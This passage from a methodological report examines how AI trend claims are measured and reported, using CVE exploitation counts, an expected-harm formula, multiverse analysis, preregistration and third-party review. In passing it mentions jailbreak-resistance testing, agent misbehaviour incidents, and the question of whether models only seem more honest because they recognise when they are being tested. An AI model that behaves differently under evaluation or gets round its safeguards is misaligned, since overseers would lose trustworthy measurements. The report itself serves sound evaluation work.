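Software security has much better counts than AI misbehaviour, and they show how a steady rate can hide a rapid rise in the number of cases. Security organisations give each publicly known flaw an identifier (a CVE), and the security firm VulnCheck lists the flaws that attackers have used. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. According to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI. VulnCheck described the share that attackers had used as stable at about 1.4%.

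If the number of published flaws doubled and the share exploited stayed constant, the number exploited would also double. That share has been constant only within 2026. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, about 1.8% of the number published that year. By mid-November 2026 it had added 1,363, an increase of 54%. Because the 2026 count covers only ten and a half months, the increase per day was larger, at 78%.

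The mid-year figures in Garrity (2026), *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, make it possible to split 2026 in two.

| Period | Flaws published | Newly listed as exploited | Exploited as a share of published | Newly exploited per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% | 2.4 |
| January to June 2026 | about 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% | 2.7 |
| July to November 13, 2026 | about 65,000 | 868 | 1.3% | 6.4 |

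The last row is the November totals minus the mid-year totals, so it is right only if VulnCheck counted the same way both times. If it did, the number of newly exploited flaws per day more than doubled after June while the share hardly moved. A security team that has to make urgent repairs would notice the rise in the daily number but have little use for the share.

Other lists show a smaller increase. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Cisco Talos, a security group, found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37%. The government's list is narrower than VulnCheck's. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, and only 12 were on the government's list.

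Comparing shares with different numerators can also mislead. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* reports that attackers exploited 422, or 1%, of the flaws published in 2025. That count excludes older flaws first exploited in 2025, whereas the 1.4% figure for 2026 includes older flaws first exploited that year. On a consistent definition, the share fell by about a quarter, but comparing the two percentages would suggest that it rose by two-fifths.

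Even under a single definition, the number of published flaws is an odd denominator, because it grows when people find flaws that were already in the software. If AI finds a thousand obscure flaws that attackers ignore, the exploited share falls without any change in attacks. Before June, Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month. In October it published 1,415, of which attackers had exploited one. The share can also rise later, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. Garrity considers it too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with the growth in published flaws.

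Flaws that involve AI are also hard to count, because the total depends on the search terms. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* found 452 AI-related flaws by searching for keywords. Including the keyword "openclaw" would have added another 536.

### Weighting misbehaviour by its harm

Counts and rates treat a deleted test file and a breached medical database as equal. Fogelson and colleagues suggest expected harm as an alternative:

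H = ε × rᵗ

Here ε is the share of cases in which a model misbehaves, t is time in years, and r is the factor by which the harm from each instance of misbehaviour grows each year as models become more capable. That harm is set to 1 in year 0. In this invented example, the frequency of misbehaviour halves every year and the harm per instance triples.

| Year | Frequency of misbehaviour | Harm per case | Expected harm per 100 uses |
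|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 4% | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 2% | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 1% | 27 | 27 |

If failures become half as frequent each year but the average harm per failure triples, expected harm rises by half each year. After three years, a benchmark that records only frequency would show a drop of seven-eighths, while expected harm would have more than tripled. Halving the frequency each year reduces expected harm only if the average harm per failure less than doubles each year.

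This measure includes the main reason people worry about more capable systems, but it depends on r, which nobody knows. The WMDP correlations suggest that potential harm grows with capability, but a rank correlation can't distinguish growth of 10% a year from tenfold growth. Small errors in r compound quickly. If frequency halves each year, expected harm after five years is about a quarter of its starting level with an r of 1.5, and 7.6 times that level with an r of 3.

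Past incidents don't help much in estimating r, because a few very bad ones can account for most of the harm. Suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $10 million. The average is about $11,000, but a random sample of 19 incidents would miss the $10 million one 98% of the time, giving an average of $1,000. OpenAI's 19 published cases aren't even a random sample. Severity grades don't solve the problem, because they rank incidents without measuring the amount of harm. The four tiers in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, are based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the behaviour.

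The harm per case also depends on how companies use the model. Giving an agent access to a company's payment system immediately raises the possible damage, and requiring a person to approve each payment lowers it. An estimate of r from one period may therefore reflect how companies used their agents more than what the models could do.

### What users, regulators and developers need

Suppose in one year the frequency of misbehaviour halves, the harm per case triples and the number of uses grows fourfold. A user who gives the new model the same low-stakes tasks, with the same permissions, has half as many failures, each probably no more harmful than before. The best measure for that user is the failure rate on tasks like their own, unadjusted for capability.

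A regulator is responsible for everyone the systems affect, so total expected harm is the right target for regulation, and it has risen sixfold (0.5 × 3 × 4). But because r is so uncertain, a regulator should look at the number of incidents, the amount of use and the severity separately before relying on any figure that combines them.

A developer that wants to know whether its safety research is working should adjust its safety results for capability. If other models of similar capability had cut their failure rates by 60%, a cut of 50% would be a poor result for its safety team. That comparison isn't enough to decide whether to release the model, because a model can be unusually safe for its capability and still do more harm than the one it replaces.

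## What reporting rules would make trend claims robust

Analysts can make a trend claim easier to check by disclosing a short list of the choices behind it, or by reporting the results under every reasonable choice. They can also commit to an analysis before the data arrive and test its predictions on later models. These rules catch different errors, and some take much more work than others.

### Disclosing a short list of choices

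The easiest rule to follow is to disclose the window, the metric and the models included in the fit. An analyst already knows these and can state them in a few lines. If the data are public, critics can then redo the analysis. Sevilla and colleagues nearly reproduced OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time because they knew which years OpenAI had covered.

But disclosing a choice doesn't show how much it matters. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI stated that it had run a virology test in a multiple-choice format with one right answer per question. In that format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, the test's developer, later ran both models in a harder format, where a model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored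 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but readers couldn't have known that another one would show a nine-point gain.

Disclosure also doesn't prevent cherry-picking. An analyst can try ten start dates, publish the most striking result and truthfully state the date.

### Running every reasonable analysis

A multiverse analysis shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each decision where the data allowed more than one, then runs the same analysis on every consistent combination of those options. The analyst reports the full spread of results and the choices that cause it.

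The method got its name in 2016 from a reanalysis of a psychology study. The study had reported that fertility affected women's religious belief differently depending on whether they were single. Varying choices such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile produced 120 versions of the first data set, and the effect was statistically significant in only seven.

A specification curve is a closely related method. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, demonstrate it on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. It has three steps:

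1. List the analyses that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. Five choices, such as which storms to leave out as outliers, gave 1,728 analyses.
2. Run them all, sort the estimates from lowest to highest, and mark under each one the choices that produced it. The estimates ran from one fewer death to 12 more. Most were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant.
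3. Test the curve as a whole. The analyst shuffles the names among the storms, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and reruns all 1,728 analyses. Many repetitions show what the curve looks like when names have no effect.

The third step needs a change for AI trends, because shuffling release dates would only test whether capability has risen at all, which nobody doubts. To test for a speed-up, an analyst can fit a steady trend to the real data, generate many artificial records by adding random errors of a realistic size to that trend, and run every analysis on each record. If 30% of the artificial records show a speed-up as large as the one in the real data, the evidence for a real speed-up is weak.

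### Forty-eight estimates from one set of models

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the ratio of AI's rate of improvement over the past year to its earlier rate. The earlier period could start in 2021, 2022, 2023 or 2024. The frontier could be defined as record-setting models or the largest companies' flagship models. Progress could be measured with a coding index, a mathematics index or a puzzle index, each with scores at a small and a large inference budget. That gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 estimates. The results below are invented.

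| Metric | Budget | Lowest of 8 estimates | Highest of 8 estimates | Estimates above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | large | 1.6 | 2.2 | 8 |
| Coding | small | 1.4 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Mathematics | large | 1.3 | 1.9 | 8 |
| Mathematics | small | 1.1 | 1.7 | 8 |
| Puzzles | large | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Puzzles | small | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 |

The estimates run from 0.5 to 2.2, and 36 of the 48 (75%) are above 1. That share depends on which options the analyst listed, so it is not the probability that progress has sped up. In *What’s a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn against this "illusion of probability". If the analyst added a second coding index that gave the same results as the first, 52 of 64 estimates would be above 1, and the share would rise to 81% without any new information.

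The estimates also share most of their data, so an unusual model or a grading mistake can move many of them together. If the errors in n estimates are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With 48 estimates and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1. The analyst has done 48 calculations but has barely more evidence than one of them provides.

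A sound report of these results would state that progress in coding and mathematics sped up under every combination of the analyst's choices, by a factor of 1.1 to 2.2, and that the puzzle results depend on those choices. It would add that moving the start date from 2021 to 2024 lowers the estimate by 0.5, while the choice between record-setters and flagship models changes it by only 0.1. The range reflects only the analyst's choices, so each estimate still needs its own interval for random error.

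The metrics and budgets have separate rows because they answer different questions. Rohrer and colleagues point out that we have no reason to expect different questions to have the same answer, so pooling the answers exaggerates the uncertainty about each one. Start dates may also need separate rows if the claim is about a particular period.

The main drawback of this approach is that people may disagree about which analyses are reasonable. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that each ran a specification curve on the same three data sets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any association was small. The other disagreed with some of the first team's choices, looked specifically at girls' use of social media, and found a substantial negative association.

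### Committing before the results arrive

An analyst who commits to a method in advance can't choose it for its results. Committing in advance is also the only one of the three rules that tests a trend as a forecast. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls such preregistration best practice. Under this practice, evaluators plan and approve their experiments, and draft the report of results, before they start setting up the model for testing.

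For a trend claim, the analyst would publish the metric, the rule for selecting models, the fitting method and a forecast for a fixed date. A forecast should include an interval, and a good scoring rule rewards intervals that are narrow but still contain the result. For an 80% interval from l to u, one standard rule is

score = (u − l) + 10 × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

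where lower is better. Suppose one forecaster predicts that time horizons will double between one and two times in the next year, and another predicts between zero and five doublings. If the result is 1.8 doublings, they score 1 and 5. If it is 2.5, the first scores 6 and the second still scores 5.

It can take years to tell two forecasts apart. A doubling time of seven months implies 1.7 doublings after a year, and one of four months implies 3.0, a difference of 1.3. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon was about two doublings wide, so a single measurement that precise might not separate the two forecasts. After two years, they would differ by 2.6 doublings.

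The metric can also change before the forecast comes due. When METR changed its task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 0.6 of a doubling, although the model was the same. Anyone registering a forecast should say how to settle it if the test changes or becomes too easy.

An arbitrary analysis is still arbitrary if analysts commit to it in advance. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole specification curve instead. Analysts would then have to list the reasonable choices before they knew which ones favoured their conclusion.

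### What existing guidance covers

Several groups have published guidance on testing AI models, but it mostly covers how to measure a model well at one date. McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, come closest to a rule for trends. They recommend reporting scores as a function of inference compute and stating protocol choices, such as how many answers a model may submit. They also recommend comparing generations of models under the same protocol and over the same range of compute. This last recommendation covers the compute budget, but not which models to include or when to start the trend.

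McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers should state which version of a model they tested, the limits on its resources, the uncertainty in its scores and the results under other conditions. They should also say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered this in advance, and how performance might improve over the next three to six months. None of the criteria covers how to calculate a trend.

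Even the forward-looking criteria would have been a change from common practice. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. None specified which results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guide, which builds on that draft, says that a test protocol should support comparisons between "models, versions, or time points", and that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. It allows different prompts, because a prompt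 that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is.

The International Network's guide leaves out the interpretation of results, which is where analysts choose endpoints and axes. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave, so it doesn't cover trends in jailbreak resistance or honesty.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with random error, including in comparisons between two models. When both models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

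SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the errors in the two scores. Suppose a new model scores 7 points higher than an old one, each score has a standard error of 3 points, and r is 0.5. The 95% interval for the gain is 1.1 to 12.9 points. An analyst who ignored the correlation would get −1.3 to 15.3 and might wrongly conclude that the gain could easily be noise. NIST has also published AI 800-3, which tests more elaborate statistical models of such uncertainty on 22 frontier models. These methods help establish whether one model is better than another, but not whether those two models were a fair choice of endpoints.

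The guidance covers comparisons between models from different dates, but it gives no rules for justifying a time window, choosing which models to fit or checking a trend on another axis.

### A minimum record

A record with nine entries would fill most of that gap: the question, the metric and its bounds, the model selection, the window and the reason for it, the budget, the denominator, the uncertainty, the results under alternatives, and the data release. The table shows this record for two published claims. The capability claim is Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. The jailbreak claim is the UK AI Security Institute's report that the time its experts needed to break a model's safeguards rose roughly 40-fold.

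| Entry | Capability claim | Jailbreak claim |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Have frontier models improved faster since reasoning models arrived? | Have leading systems become harder for experts to jailbreak for biological misuse? |
| Metric and its bounds | ECI, in points, with no fixed maximum and an arbitrary zero | Time to find a universal jailbreak, with no maximum, though testers may stop before finding one |
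| Model selection | Models that beat all earlier releases | Two unnamed systems |
| Window and reason | March 2022, the date of the earliest score, to early 2026 | The six months between the two releases |
| Budget | Not held constant | Unequal: a publicly known weakness broke the first system, and the second needed a new attack |
| Denominator | Points per year, with no adjustment for cost | Hours per system, for one category of misuse |
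| Uncertainty | Stability checks, but no formal interval for the speed-up | One time per system, so no interval |
| Results under alternatives | Similar with three other ways of preparing the data and on two other metrics, but no speed-up on WeirdML | Other recent models took 30 minutes to five hours, and one took ten minutes outside biology |
| Data release | Scores are public | System names are not public |

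Epoch AI can fill in nearly every entry in the record, and the record still adds information to its headline claim. Epoch AI notes that models began to use more inference compute in the same months that reasoning models arrived, so the speed-up did not occur at a fixed compute budget. Its stability checks run trials with some data left out and keep any curve that beats the overall winner in at least 5% of them. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

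The jailbreak record changes the claim much more. Its entries support a comparison of two systems, but not a rate of improvement. To claim a rate, the Institute would need to explain why it chose those two systems and test more systems with the same effort.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a fuller budget entry. In it, a developer reports that its staff spent 240 hours developing the 47 jailbreaking techniques and other ways around its safeguards that it tried. A later team could match that effort, or at least say how far its own differed.

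### Which disputes the rules would settle

The rules would have settled some of the disputes over AI trends, but not those about causes or about what a metric means.

| Dispute | Disclosing choices | Running every reasonable analysis | Committing in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did training compute double every 3.4 or 5.7 months? | Settles it, because the windows differ | Also shows how sensitive the figure is | Shows that the 3.4-month trend did not last |
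| Is AI work getting more expensive relative to human work? | Largely settles it, if the cost of each run is public | Adds little | Adds little |
| Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed? | Shows the baseline and the models used | Gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times | Could test whether the faster pace lasts |
| Is Claude Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Opus 4.8? | Shows the grading rule | Shows that the answer depends on the rule | Stops the evaluator from choosing a rule after seeing the results |
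| Why did OpenAI's pretraining loss fall so fast in 2026? | Does not settle it | Does not settle it | Could help, because catching up predicts a slowdown |
| Are newer models more honest, or better at recognising tests? | Does not settle it | Does not settle it | Does not settle it without a new experiment |
| Does capability have a natural scale? | Does not settle it | Does not settle it | Does not settle it |

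In the dispute over costs, stating the denominator carefully would have exposed the problem with Ord's hourly figures. But Redwood Research could make a better estimate only because it had METR's data on individual runs, so the record needs an entry for data release.

A multiverse analysis is least useful for answering Lewis's objection that AI capability has no natural scale. If every scale that keeps the models in the same order counted as reasonable, the range of results would be unlimited. The analyst has to exclude most of these scales, which requires an argument about what the scale is for. Committing to a scale in advance stops the analyst from switching later but doesn't make it the right one.

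Claims about what caused a trend need different evidence. More analyses of Anthropic's scores can't show whether AI assistance or larger-scale reinforcement learning made them rise faster, because both explanations fit the same scores. Predictions made in advance help only where the two explanations imply different future results.

### Cost and gaming

Much of a multiverse analysis takes little extra work. In the invented grid, changing the start date or the model selection takes only computer time, because every version uses the same scores. The three metrics and two budgets take more work, because they require six sets of test results for each model. An evaluator can often halve that number by running each model once at the large budget and recording when it solves each task, as McFadyen and colleagues did. The evaluator can then use the same run to find the score at any smaller budget,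 unless telling the model about the smaller limit would have changed how it worked.

Small organisations may still be unable to afford large budgets. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. For trend claims, the first step should be the nine-entry record, because it costs almost nothing and an evaluator who can't afford a second budget can say so there.

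People can also game each rule. Someone who wants a particular conclusion can fill a multiverse with similar analyses that support it, or leave the multiverse unpublished if the results don't support it. Padding would be harder if someone with no stake in the result listed the reasonable analyses. Advance commitments can also be reported selectively. A company that privately registers 20 independent forecasts, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of at least one success to advertise. A public register would prevent this by showing the failures too.

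None of the rules stops a developer from training its models to do well on a known metric. To prevent that, evaluators need private tasks, which they need to replace as the tasks leak or become too easy.

### Confidential evidence

Companies hold some of the best evidence about trends and have reasons to keep it private. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, give those details to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party.

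METR's work with Anthropic shows what such a reviewer can add. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR, which had seen non-public material, found that an internal survey on the use of the model gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that would be hard to find without seeing the individual answers.

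METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR separated the conclusion from the argument for it, which told readers more than a simple endorsement would have.

Outside review has limits, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. As a partial remedy, the company and the reviewer could agree beforehand that the reviewer may publish the nine-entry record and the full range of estimates, even if the underlying scores stay private. A ratio of 1.9 reveals little about how any model works. A second reviewer could check the first reviewer's choices by independently calculating the range from the same private data, but this would not check the company's choice of what to share.

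### Policies that need a single threshold

A safety policy has to lead to a decision, and a range of estimates may not give a clear one. For example, Anthropic's threshold is twice the earlier pace, while METR's main estimate is 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. If those estimates used the policy's baseline, a rule based on the main analysis would not apply yet. A rule that required only one reasonable analysis to reach 2 would already apply, and a rule that required all of them to reach 2 would be far from applying.

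The choice between such rules depends on the cost of each mistake. If acting too early costs F and acting too late costs M, it is worth acting once the probability that progress has really crossed the threshold exceeds

F / (F + M)

If acting too late is nine times as bad, that probability is 10%. The share of analyses above the threshold can't be used as the probability, for the same reason that 36 estimates out of 48 didn't mean a probability of 75%. Someone has to judge how believable each analysis is.

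A company can make much of that judgment in advance. In another hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer raises its risk level if a model meets at least three of five conditions, such as beating human experts on two or more benchmarks, and shares this rule with the British and American government institutes before testing begins. A policy based on the speed of progress, or on a limit on pretraining loss, could similarly name one main analysis for the threshold and require the company to collect better evidence within a fixed time whenever any registered alternative crosses the threshold first.
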